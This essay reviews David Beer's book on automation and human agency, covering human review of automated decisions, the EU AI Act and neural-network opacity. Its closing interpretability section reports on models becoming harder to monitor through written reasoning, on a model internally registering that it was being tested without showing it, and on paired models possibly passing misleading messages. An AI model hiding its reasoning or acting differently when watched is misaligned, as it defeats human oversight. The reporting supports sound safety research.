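# David Beer's The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking (2022) on automation and human agency

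## The book and its two pairs of opposing forces

David Beer's *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2022) is a short book of social theory about automated systems, from the software that filters a news feed to the neural networks used in artificial intelligence. Beer, a professor of sociology at the University of York, studies how people frame, imagine and use these systems. He argues that two pairs of opposing forces shape automation. In the first, designers and companies take people out of decisions, then find reasons to bring them back. In the second, they build systems to extend what people can know, but nobody can fully explain how the resulting systems work.

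*The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* has six chapters and about 150 pages. Four longer chapters, each built around one main concept, sit between an introduction and a conclusion. The publisher lists the cases as the art market, the smart home, financial technology, AI patents and neural networks. Bristol University Press published the book on 30 November 2022. Some copies and catalogues give the year as 2023, and the American hardback of Beer's *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2023) came out in January of that year. A paperback followed in February 2024, a date that appears in Progressive Geographies' *David Beer, The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* (2024).

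OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on the day the book was first published. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) gives the date, and Willison (2025) reproduces the launch announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. All of Beer's cases therefore predate ChatGPT. Large language models, the text-producing systems on which such chatbots run, already existed, and OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, but most people had not yet talked to one.

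Beer came to algorithmic thinking through his work on data. In *Data Quirks and Impressions*, an interview with Harrison Smith of the University of Sheffield, he groups three of his earlier books as a "loose trilogy" on how data circulate: *Popular Culture and New Media* (2013) covers culture, *Metric Power* (2016) covers politics and everyday life, and *The Data Gaze* (2019) covers the analysts and software firms that turn data into something a manager can act on. He then felt he had nothing more to say about data, and wrote a book on the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who had asked how the tensions and conflicts of social life play out. The central idea of *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking* may have come from Simmel. Beer is also to lead York's part in the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, according to the centre's profile page, *David Beer*.

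Beer did not originally plan to write about tension. In *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking is here*, a newsletter post announcing the book, he recalls that he began writing in 2019 and struggled to start and to finish because the framing kept changing. Then he realised that two of his draft chapters argued opposite things. He concluded that each had caught a real force and that the forces pulled in different directions, so he made their opposition his subject. "Automation is tense," he writes. The anecdote doesn't prove anything about automation, since two contradictory drafts may only mean that an author has not made up his mind. Evidence that the contradiction lies in the systems and in what people want from them has to come from the book's cases.

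### What Beer means by algorithmic thinking

An algorithm, such as long division, is a set of instructions that turns an input into an output in a finite number of steps. Beer (2017), in *The Social Power of Algorithms*, treats algorithms as the decision-making parts of code. His most famous example is PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed in 1998 for what became Google's search engine. PageRank scores a web page by the links that point to it, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pages. The search engine uses this score to help decide which results to put first.

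People wrote the PageRank rule. In machine learning they write the rule only indirectly, by supplying many examples and a measure of success. A training program then adjusts the system's internal numbers until the outputs do well on that measure. Engineers can build a spam filter this way from thousands of messages that users have marked as junk, without listing suspicious words. A neural network is a machine-learning system whose adjustable numbers are the strengths of connections between many simple units, and "deep learning" means using networks with many layers of these units. The difference between written and learned rules matters a good deal for Beer's argument about knowledge, because millions of adjusted numbers come with no explanation and an engineer can't read them like a rule that a colleague wrote.

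A human in the loop is a person who reviews, approves or can overrule an automated decision, such as a bank employee who must sign off every loan that a program recommends. People who only helped develop the system are not in the loop in this sense. OpenAI (2022), for example, trained ChatGPT with the help of people who wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's answers by quality, but those people do not approve each answer before a user reads it.

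Algorithmic thinking is a looser notion, and Beer seems content to leave it that way. Going by his usage, it covers both the reasoning that automated systems carry out and the outlook that favours handing decisions to them. Both parts build on his 2017 article, in which he argued that algorithms have social power as working code, which sorts and ranks, and also as an idea, because the word suggests something neutral, efficient and objective and so helps new systems gain acceptance. The article also dealt with how human and machine agency mesh, and the book adds a sustained account of opposing forces.

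A tension, in the book's sense, is the strain between two forces that pull an automated system in opposite directions. A single company may want both a system that no employee can tamper with and an employee who can step in when the system goes wrong, so a tension need not be a dispute between supporters and opponents of technology. The book's introduction, *Tense Thinking and the Myths of an Algorithmic New Life* (Beer, 2023, dated by the chapters' online release), contrasts this strain with the picture of sleek technologies advancing towards goals that everybody shares. Beer starts to list what algorithms now affect, including entertainment, financial trading, insurance, credit, housing and border controls, but stops because the list would be impossible to complete.

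### The algorithmic new life

Beer calls that smoother picture the algorithmic new life, the promise that automation is about to bring a better way of living. He adapts it from Henri Lefebvre, a French thinker who died in 1991 and spent much of his career on the sociology of everyday life. According to Moran's *Modern life is rubbish*, Lefebvre thought the dramatic technological changes of the twentieth century had brought no equivalent improvement in people's daily lives. Anyone who holds that view will be suspicious of new promises that daily life is about to improve.

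In the second chapter, *The Pursuit of Posthuman Security*, Beer (2023) gives the example of a 2018 television advert by the technology company Hdac. It showed a tidy automated home and credited its comfort and safety to blockchain, a digital record shared across many computers so that past entries are hard to alter. The advert did not explain what blockchain was or how Hdac would use it. Beer links the advert's talk of building the future directly to Lefebvre, since the blockchain home is also "just around the corner".

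The promised new life tends to remain out of reach. Beer had made a similar point about data analytics in the interview, where he compared its promises to a horizon that people work towards and never reach, but he did not dismiss them as idle. An organisation that believes in perfect, data-driven decisions will buy software and change its routines now, so the promise of an ideal system helps a cruder one spread. This helps explain the word "myths" in the title of the introduction. A promise can be false as a forecast and still affect what people build, so it can be studied even where the new life fails to arrive.

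Ural (2023), in *David Beer, The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, reports that Beer asks how algorithmic thinking functions and what it does, without celebrating it or presenting it as dystopian.

### A plane with two axes

According to Ural's review, the book's introduction uses a two-dimensional space as a visual metaphor for these forces. One axis runs from the human to the humanless, that is, from decisions that people make or control to decisions in which they have no part. The other runs from the known to the unknown. An automated system has a position in this space at any given moment, and the competing forces move it around.

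In his newsletter post, Beer promises four concepts for analysing the tensions, and these appear in the titles of the four middle chapters. Judging by Ural's chapter summaries, each has a fairly clear direction on the plane. Posthuman security is safety sought by designing a system so that people cannot interfere with it, and it pulls towards the humanless. Overstepping is Beer's word for automation going past the point that people will supposedly accept, and the worry about it pulls back towards the human. The super cognizer is an imagined system or system-aided person that knows far more than an unaided human could, and it represents the pull towards the known. Nonknowledge is a term from the French writer Georges Bataille that Beer applies to what remains unknown inside systems built to produce knowledge, and it represents the pull towards the unknown.

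The cases that Ural summarises suggest that two axes are needed, because systems that involve fewer people are not always less understood. Blockchain keeps people out, and its promoters say this delivers certainty because buyers can trust a record that no one can meddle with. The designers of deep-learning systems also try to reduce human intervention, but the result is decisions that nobody can fully explain. Both lie towards the humanless end of one axis, but they point in different directions on the other.

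So the second dimension is of some use, but the plane is still a metaphor and has no scale. It is also not always clear whose knowledge the second axis refers to. The viewer of the Hdac advert hears that the home is secure but learns nothing about the technology that secures it, so the same system might count as known to an engineer and unknown to the family living with it.

In the concluding chapter, *Algorithmic Thinking and the Will to Automate* (the "will" is the drive to extend automation), Beer (2023) gives two reasons for not assigning each system a permanent position on the plane. Automated systems keep changing, because their makers keep recoding them and have designed them around the ideal of continual advance. And even if they all stopped changing, he thinks, there would be too many forms of algorithmic thinking, and too much dispute about them, for anyone to map the whole. He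 therefore studies the tensions rather than treating algorithms as "a fixed object of study". Ural compares the movement between the human and the humanless, and between the known and the unknown, to a tide, with each returning in turn.

The argument from change is persuasive. A statement such as "no person checks these decisions" may be true in March and false in April because the company has hired checkers, and a theory made of fixed categories would miss that change. The argument from variety is weaker because it also counts against Beer. He claims in the same chapter that very little lies outside algorithmic thinking and its tensions, but if the forms of algorithmic thinking are too many to map, it is not obvious how he can know that the same tensions occur in nearly all of them. A handful of well-chosen cases can show that a tension exists, but not how common it is.

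### An illustration: the video feed

The following example of a recommendation system is invented to show how movement on the two axes might look. According to Ural, recommendation systems come up in the book, but this example is not one of Beer's case studies.

Suppose a video service has a small team of editors who pick twenty videos each morning for a front page that all visitors see. The catalogue grows to several million videos, and the company replaces the editors with a machine-learning system. The system uses what each viewer has watched, skipped and searched for to estimate how long they would watch each of a few hundred candidate videos, then ranks the videos by those estimates. No employee chooses anyone's list. The company would probably present the change as a convenience that helps people get through so much material. Beer expected this justification for such filtering in *Embedded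 power of algorithms*, an earlier article that discusses Facebook's news feed. On the first axis, the service has moved a long way towards the humanless.

Then parents complain that the feed has led their children from cartoons to violent clips. Advertisers grow nervous, and the company hires reviewers who can remove a video or bar it from recommendation. People are involved again, but they now catch what the system should not have shown, whereas the editors chose what was worth showing. A year later the company uses the reviewers' decisions to train a second system that detects violent clips, and it lays off half the reviewers. Anyone who had classified the service as "automated" or "supervised" at any point would soon have had to change the label.

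The service has also been moving on the second axis. Its recommendation system has found patterns that no editor could have found, so the company now knows, for example, that people who watch bread-making videos late in the evening often go on to films about restoring old tools. But if a viewer asks why a particular clip came third in the list, the engineers may be unable to explain it in plain words. They can point to an estimate and the millions of trained numbers used to calculate it, but the procedure that found the pattern did not record a reason for it.

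These two movements interfere with each other. A reviewer can take down a violent clip, but unless someone knows why the system favoured it, nobody can be confident of stopping the next one. The company could hire more reviewers, which costs money and moves the service back towards the human end. It could also switch to a simpler system that its engineers understand, but it would lose some of the patterns that made the feed worth having.

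## Taking people out of automated decisions and putting them back

### Security without people

People make mistakes, take bribes and alter records, so a designer who wants a safe system may try to build one that nobody can interfere with. This is the idea behind posthuman security. Beer's main example is blockchain. The voiceover in Hdac's smart-home advert credited blockchain with making the platform "smart and secure" but didn't explain the word, and Beer concludes that it had become a byword for technical security.

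A blockchain is a list of records, and many computers each keep a copy of it. Software groups new records into blocks and runs each block through a formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one letter in a block changes its hash. Each block also contains the hash of the block before it.

Suppose block 40 records that Anna sold a print to Ben, and a thief later changes "Ben" to "Carl". The hash of block 40 no longer matches the copy stored in block 41. The thief can update block 41, but this changes its hash and breaks the link to block 42, and so on to the end of the chain. The other computers still hold the old version and will reject the new one. On Bitcoin, the thief would have to redo a huge amount of calculation for every altered block, and do it faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

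This protects an entry from alteration once the network has accepted it. The protection is much weaker if one company runs all the computers, because that company can rewrite every copy. Viewers of the Hdac advert had no way to tell whether one company would run them all.

Beer's other case is the art market, where Ural (2023) reports that blockchain again appeals because it keeps people out. A painting's price depends heavily on who made it and who has owned it. A dealer who supplies that history also profits from the sale, so the buyer may prefer a record that the dealer cannot edit later.

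But programmers still write the code, sometimes badly, and somebody still has to enter the data. If a forger registers a fake as a genuine work, the blockchain will store the false entry as securely as a true one. Likewise, a perfect log of every time a smart home's front door unlocked would not make the home safer if the installer had kept the password.

Kelsie Nabben, who has written a book on blockchain security, describes how much human work goes into it. In *Decentralised Digital Security E-book Out Now (Open Access)*, she puts losses from attacks on cryptocurrency systems in April 2026 at about $651 million. Attackers often deceive users or compromise the interface used to approve payments. Investigators, exchanges and friendly hackers then try to trace, freeze or rescue the money. These losses don't show that blockchain records are easy to alter, because a thief who tricks an owner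 into approving a transfer leaves the chain intact. The permanence of the record then makes the theft harder to undo. Beer titled his chapter "The Pursuit of Posthuman Security", and "pursuit" seems the right word, since designers can aim for a system beyond human interference but people remain involved in it.

### The human being in the mortgage advert

In *Overstepping and the Navigation of the Perceived Limits of Algorithmic Thinking*, Beer (2023) begins his account of overstepping with a full-page advert that the private bank Investec ran in the *Financial Times* on 7 March 2020. Investec asked who would be most likely to grant the reader a mortgage, an algorithm or a human being. The background was a black-and-white photograph of a person sitting comfortably, who might have been either the customer or the lender.

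Beer sees Investec's offer of a person as a way to stand out from other organisations, which had been presenting themselves as algorithmic, and so neutral and efficient. He doesn't take it as a protest against automation, though it looks like one. In his view, companies that make this offer are usually selling "a different version" of being algorithmic. They knowingly put the human back so that they can use automation "without appearing to be too automated". Investec wanted to avoid overstepping a perceived limit, which lies wherever the bank thinks its customers will begin to object.

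According to Ural's review, Beer also finds people being brought back as quality control, as a sign of precision and care. The advert makes a different promise, since a lender who is more likely to grant a mortgage is more lenient or flexible, but not necessarily more accurate. A bank could employ somebody to make exceptions for good customers or to catch the program's mistakes. A picture of a person in a chair could advertise either job, but the two would call for different skills and might lead to opposite decisions on the same application.

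### Does putting people back help automation spread?

The two chapters suggest an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Automation gains authority when its makers exclude people from it.
2. Exclusion sooner or later meets a limit on what, in the makers' view, people will accept.
3. Companies respond by bringing people back, in a visible role.
4. Automation can then spread further than it could have without them.

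Beer is least explicit about the claim that automation spreads further when people are put back into decisions. The claim seems to follow from his calling their return a version of automation, since a return that made organisations automate less would be a retreat from it.

The claim that excluding people brings authority is plausible for record-keeping, where nobody wants a clerk to have discretion over past records. It is less plausible where a system judges people. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented profiles whose features vary. The probability that job seekers chose a profile was 0.287 higher when a person made the decision after suggestions from an AI than when the AI decided alone. It was 0.257 higher when the AI screened candidates first and a person then decided. Excluding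 people from decisions may therefore put off those being assessed, even if it impresses the system's buyer.

The same results are good evidence for a limit on what people will accept. Human involvement mattered more to respondents than a right of appeal, an opt-out or an audit for bias. They also slightly preferred an AI that only made suggestions to one that screened candidates. The limit may not be fixed. As the AI made more errors, the value respondents placed on the other safeguards stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance, but the value they placed on human involvement did not.

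Some companies may bring people back because of this limit, but a company can also hire reviewers because its system keeps failing or because the law requires them. Investec may not have "reinserted" anyone. As a private bank, it may have had human lenders all along, in which case it was advertising its existing staff. The advert is evidence of what Investec thought its customers feared, but we can learn very little from it about how the bank made its lending decisions.

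Restoring human oversight could speed automation up or hold it back. The hiring experiment offers some support for the first possibility, since adding a person made the system more acceptable than AI deciding alone. But to show that human reviewers help automation spread, one would need to test whether employers who must include a reviewer automate more than employers who may automate freely.

The effect of human review on automation depends largely on how the review works. If a loan officer must assess every application from scratch, the bank can lend only as fast as its officers can read. If officers look only at the one application in ten that a program flags, they can cover ten times as many applications, and the bank can still say that it has human review. Beer's argument requires this lighter kind of review to be the common one. It is certainly cheaper, but companies' adverts are poor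 evidence of how often they use it.

### How much a reviewer corrects

Even a reviewer with real authority may not change much. In an invented example, a lender's program makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. The program flags 100 decisions for a human reviewer, including 20 of the wrong ones. The reviewer corrects 10 of these, so 40 errors remain and the error rate falls from 5% to 4%.

| What the reviewer does with the 100 flagged decisions | Wrong decisions left |
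|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 |
| Corrects 10 of the 20 errors | 40 |
| Corrects 10 errors, but reverses 10 correct decisions | 50 |
| Corrects all 20 errors | 30 |

A reviewer who approves everything provides nominal oversight, because a person is in the loop but the outcomes don't change. Oversight is effective to the extent that it removes errors without adding new ones. In all four cases, the lender could truthfully tell customers that a person had examined every flagged decision. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 30 errors in place, because the program never flagged them.

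*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence on whether it is realistic to assume that the reviewer misses half the errors. The researchers tested an arrangement a little like the flagged pile. They gave people the 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. They compared people's accuracy in a baseline condition with their accuracy under two kinds of assistance. One of these, called Top-2, presumably drew on the model's two leading answers.

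On the questions the model had got right, Top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over the baseline (p = 0.006, so a gain this large would be unlikely by chance). On the questions the model had got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.213), though with so few questions the test could also have missed a modest gain. The researchers take this as a sign that people relied too much on the AI. They may be right, although people with assistance did no worse on the model's errors than those in the baseline condition. Still, a lender hires a reviewer mainly to deal with the cases the program gets wrong, and the assistance helped least with those.

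Some of the evidence is encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines the review of cases in which a court may rule against someone who has failed to respond to a claim. An AI assistant did better than unassisted people on every legal requirement tested. People who used it accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and on most requirements they did better than the assistant alone.

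That result is hard to reconcile with the instructions given to workshop participants in a later study. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) told them that people are unable to make AI systems more accurate. It gave a sensible reason for pessimism, which is that organisations use only systems that are already very good at their task, so an overseer has trouble finding the errors that remain. In the lending illustration, 19 of every 20 decisions are right, and a reviewer who has just agreed with the program many times in a row is not in the best state to notice the wrong one. But this seems to make improving accuracy difficult rather than impossible, and better design might help.

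To improve human review, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and that they give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. It describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a model's score, which did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. A loan officer who records a decision first has at least formed a view before seeing the score. The text also recommends a workload that leaves reviewers time to think. These measures cost money and slow the system down.

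### The limit in European law

The EU's AI Act makes it a legal duty to put people back into some automated decisions. Beer's book came out before the Act became law, so applying his idea of overstepping to it goes beyond the book. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the designers must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The rule would therefore cover a bank in the EU that used an algorithm to decide on mortgages.

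It would not do so yet, because amendments now in force have moved the start of the duties for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives the same new date, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Lenders still have some such duties in the meantime, because older EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

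Article 14 only partly fits Beer's argument. A company that meets this and the other requirements may lawfully sell or use a system that makes serious decisions about people, so the overseer is part of what permits the automation. But Article 14 also requires the oversight to be effective, which a company with only a photograph of a loan officer would fail to meet, and this requirement does not fit his argument.

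Companies would not need sixteen extra months just to issue a reassuring message, but the delay reveals little about how heavy the oversight duty is on its own, because legislators postponed a whole package of duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the original proposal, lists human oversight alongside duties such as risk management and record-keeping. The European Parliament also gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the new dates.

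### The leaders' dispute of November 2026

People have since begun to argue publicly about much larger handovers of decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, covers a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) says the Axios report described people inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, who think that sufficiently advanced AI could one day take over some decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a handover of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of agency and control.

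Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In the post that Castro quotes, he wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei.

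These rivals all placed themselves on the human side of the line, much as Investec had. Beer did not write about this dispute, but his concept of overstepping fits it quite well. Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more work and make more decisions on their own. A leader can firmly reject rule by machines while his company continues to automate, because a limit on such rule still allows a great deal of automation. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said Claude was already writing over 90% of its codebase in September.

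However, the fit is not evidence of bad faith, because Amodei may believe, as most people do, that writing software and governing a country are different things. He also warned that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A company that kept to such a limit would automate less of its own research, so the statement could turn out to be a restraint, depending on what Anthropic and its rivals do.

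Beer defines overstepping by what people seem willing to accept, so a convincing display of human control can satisfy them whether or not anyone has real control. The concept explains well why a company would want a person in view, and why it might settle for the cheapest one. But we can't use it to distinguish a safeguard from a reassuring message, because in Beer's account either can satisfy people.

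An outsider would need to look at the decisions themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, to find out whether the reviewer is rubber-stamping. In the lending illustration, a full audit of the 90 flagged decisions that the reviewer left alone would turn up 10 errors. The other 30 errors are among the 900 decisions that no person saw, so somebody would have to audit those as well.

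## Extending what can be known and building what cannot be explained

An auditor who found one of those 30 unseen errors would want to know why the program had made it. If the program is a neural network, the lender may have no good answer, even though it probably bought the program because it could find patterns no loan officer would notice. Beer's second pair of forces concerns this combination of more knowledge and less explanation.

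### Super cognizers

In the book's fourth chapter, *(Dreaming of) Super Cognizers and the Stretching of the Known*, Beer (2023) studies the strain that arises as people try to extend the limits of the knowable. He does not think these limits are fixed, and he does not try to establish where they lie. The super cognizer, a system that knows far more than an unaided human could, is something people dream of, so the chapter covers what people expect from such systems as well as what the systems deliver.

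Ural gives social media feeds and workplace surveillance as the chapter's cases. In a hypothetical example of the second, a warehouse supervisor can watch perhaps five of 200 workers at once. Handheld scanners log every item the workers pick up, and software compares the gaps between scans with last month's to predict who will miss Friday's target. The gaps are new knowledge, since nobody could have timed them all before. But the prediction is still a guess, and the log doesn't show whether a worker spent a four-minute pause chatting or waiting for a forklift. A manager who thinks of the software as a super cognizer is less likely to ask the worker what happened.

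Beer opens the chapter with Annette Markham's 2021 analysis of eight public engagement experiments, in which people discussed the future of digital technology. When prompted, they readily criticised platforms and devices, but they still treated the predicted futures as fixed. Markham argues that such talk strengthens "the dominant frames of inevitability and powerlessness".

If Markham is right, a company doesn't have to persuade the warehouse workers that monitoring is fair. It only needs them to expect that monitoring will come whatever they think of it. But eight events are a small base for a claim about the public, and a worker who has no say and calls the scanners inevitable may be right. Beer takes some hope from Markham's work because he thinks provoking people may shift the limits on what they can imagine. The evidence for this is mixed, since prompting brought out the criticism but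 did not remove the sense of inevitability.

### Hidden layers and nonknowledge

The pull towards the unknown comes from how a neural network works. Suppose a network has to recognise a handwritten zero, an example Fazi (2021) discusses in *Beyond Human*. The input layer holds the brightness of each pixel as a number. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. For example, inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 with strengths of 2 and −3 give a total of 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. Later layers do the same with the numbers from the previous layer, and the output layer gives a score for each digit.

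The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. During training, a procedure called back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error in the final scores and slightly adjusts that connection's strength. After thousands of examples, images of zeros get a high score for zero.

"Hidden" means only that these units are neither input nor output. An engineer can print every number in them and check every sum, but nobody chose a meaning for the 1.2, and checking the sums will not reveal one.

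Beer applies Bataille's term nonknowledge to this condition. Bataille used it for something like what a thinker runs into after pushing knowledge as far as it will go, not for a fact that nobody has looked up yet. The term suits neural networks in one respect, because the training that makes them useful also produces numbers that nobody can interpret. But whether people will ever understand those numbers is an empirical question, and Bataille's term can make it sound settled.

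### Did the engineers want mystery?

In a 2023 article for The Conversation that draws on the book, Beer goes further and argues that unknowability has been a goal in developing neural networks from the beginning. He grants that complexity and trade secrecy partly explain why people can't see how these systems work, but he thinks there is also an ethos that values the unexplainable. He looks for it in the recollections of people who built the early machines.

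In 1956 the mathematician Jack Cowan visited Wilfred Taylor in London and saw a learning machine that Taylor had spent several years building by hand. It seemed able to learn associations and retrieve data. Cowan asked how it worked and concluded that Taylor "didn't really understand himself what was going on". In the late 1970s the psychologist David Rumelhart and his colleague Jay McClelland spent "hours and hours and hours" tinkering with computer models. Rumelhart recalled that they too didn't know why their models worked, why they failed or what was critical about them.

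These stories are decent evidence that working networks came before explanations of them, although the first rests on what Cowan remembered some forty years later. They give no evidence that anybody preferred it that way. Rumelhart, one of Beer's own sources, seems to be describing a problem, and he was trying to explain what the hidden layers do. His 1986 paper on back-propagation with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, which Fazi quotes, reported that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain".

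Beer next argues that the designers modeled neural networks on the brain, which was itself a mystery. James Anderson, a longtime neural network researcher, said in 1998 that the main discovery of brain research seemed to be that "we really don't know what is going on". But its mystery would carry over to the networks only if they copied the brain closely, and an artificial neuron does only a little multiplication and addition. People also build models of things to understand them. Beer himself cites Anderson and the journalist Edward Rosenfeld, who describe the work of the 1940s as an attempt to understand the nervous system as well as to imitate it.

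Beer's best evidence that researchers wanted systems that cannot be explained, rather than just having difficulty explaining them, is a 1993 interview in which the researcher Teuvo Kohonen said that a self-organising system "is my dream". Kohonen wanted a system that could manage itself much as the nervous system does. But he wanted it partly to make other machines easier to understand. He imagined using it in a monitoring panel for aircraft, cars and nuclear power stations, on which "you could see immediately what condition the system is in".

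Carver Mead, an engineer who built brain-inspired hardware, wanted adaptive systems because he thought the real world was too variable for fixed rules. A machine that works out its own rules will have rules that no person wrote, so some opacity was a foreseeable side effect of what Kohonen and Mead wanted. A patient who takes a drug knowing that it causes drowsiness is not pursuing drowsiness, and Beer's word "pursued" blurs the difference between expecting an effect and seeking it.

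The added layers seem to have made networks even harder to explain. Beer cites the science writer Larry Hardesty, who describes networks of one layer in the 1960s, two or three in the 1980s, and as many as 50 more recently. Each layer transforms the data again, which makes it harder to trace an answer back to the input.

Beer then claims that people came to regard the more opaque system as the more advanced one. His argument depends heavily on this step, but the history he recounts counts against it. When Taylor could not explain the machine, Cowan wondered whether there was "something fishy about it", and Beer reports that uncertainty about neural networks fed scepticism in the 1960s. People accepted the networks later, when they could read postal codes, translate and win at Go. The best-performing systems have also been among the hardest to explain, so it is hard to tell whether people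 admire the performance or the opacity. Beer cites no test that would separate the two, such as showing buyers two equally accurate systems, only one of which explains its answers, and asking which is more advanced.

It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that indifference to explanation could fill the world with systems nobody understands, even if nobody wanted them to be mysterious. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001, in a passage that Fazi quotes, that in algorithmic modelling "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". Researchers who think this way will give up explanation for accuracy whenever they have to choose.

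Beer also mentions that a patent search for the exact phrase "neural networks" returned 135,828 results. He uses the figure to show how far the technology has spread, but companies can patent things they never build, so the count is better evidence of ambition than of use. It is not evidence of whether inventors valued opacity.

### Nothing to translate

Beer quotes Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation at the University of Sussex, on the opacity of hidden layers, but her own argument differs considerably from his. A person recognises a zero because it looks like an upright oval, while a network detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels in tables of numbers. Fazi argues that no programmer could have devised the abstractions the network forms. She calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable, a term Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied to rival scientific theories,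 meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. Someone who examines a network's inner workings may therefore find that "there is nothing to translate".

If Beer is right about the engineers' motives, engineers with other motives might build networks that people can understand. The difficulty Fazi describes would remain even if explanation were every engineer's only goal. It would also remain if the companies disclosed everything, since it does not come from trade secrets or from the public's inability to read code.

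Her argument leaves open the possibility that researchers might come to understand a network by acquiring new concepts. Following Kuhn, she separates translating a term from interpreting it, and an outsider can learn what a term means even when their own language has no equivalent. Her argument is less convincing where it moves from how a network forms its abstractions to what they are about. A network and a person could form the idea of a car in entirely different ways and still both have it. Researchers can look inside networks to check whether they do.

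### Has explanation receded?

Beer ended his article with a prediction that explainable AI is likely to get further away. The most relevant field is interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained models, and its two best-known corporate teams have both adopted less ambitious goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could directly help to solve. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team's long-term aim had been to understand fully how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety research that may produce useful results within 18 months.

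Lindsey also gives perhaps the best evidence for Beer's prediction. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

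The same update contains evidence against him, because translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. While a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy receives only those words and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The researchers train the two copies together, judging the descriptions only by how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals.

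When the researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested, but this did not appear in its output. They checked their case studies by independent methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, so a pair of models could in principle pass information in phrases that mislead a human reader. Tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

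Other researchers read the middle layers more directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents there. These are hidden layers in Beer's sense, and people can now put some of what they represent into words.

Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, poses a more radical challenge in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, took such neurons as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks they misread the evidence, and that the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both.

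Cammarata retrained the network with some ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes also remained broadly interpretable. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined served one main function, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

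If this holds up, adding layers need not make a network harder to read, and Fazi's black box contains much that people can translate. One neuron, for example, responds to the Titanic. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata himself calls the claim a working hypothesis. The two percentages may not conflict as badly as they seem to, since someone could look up nine in ten words of a foreign novel and still not follow the plot.

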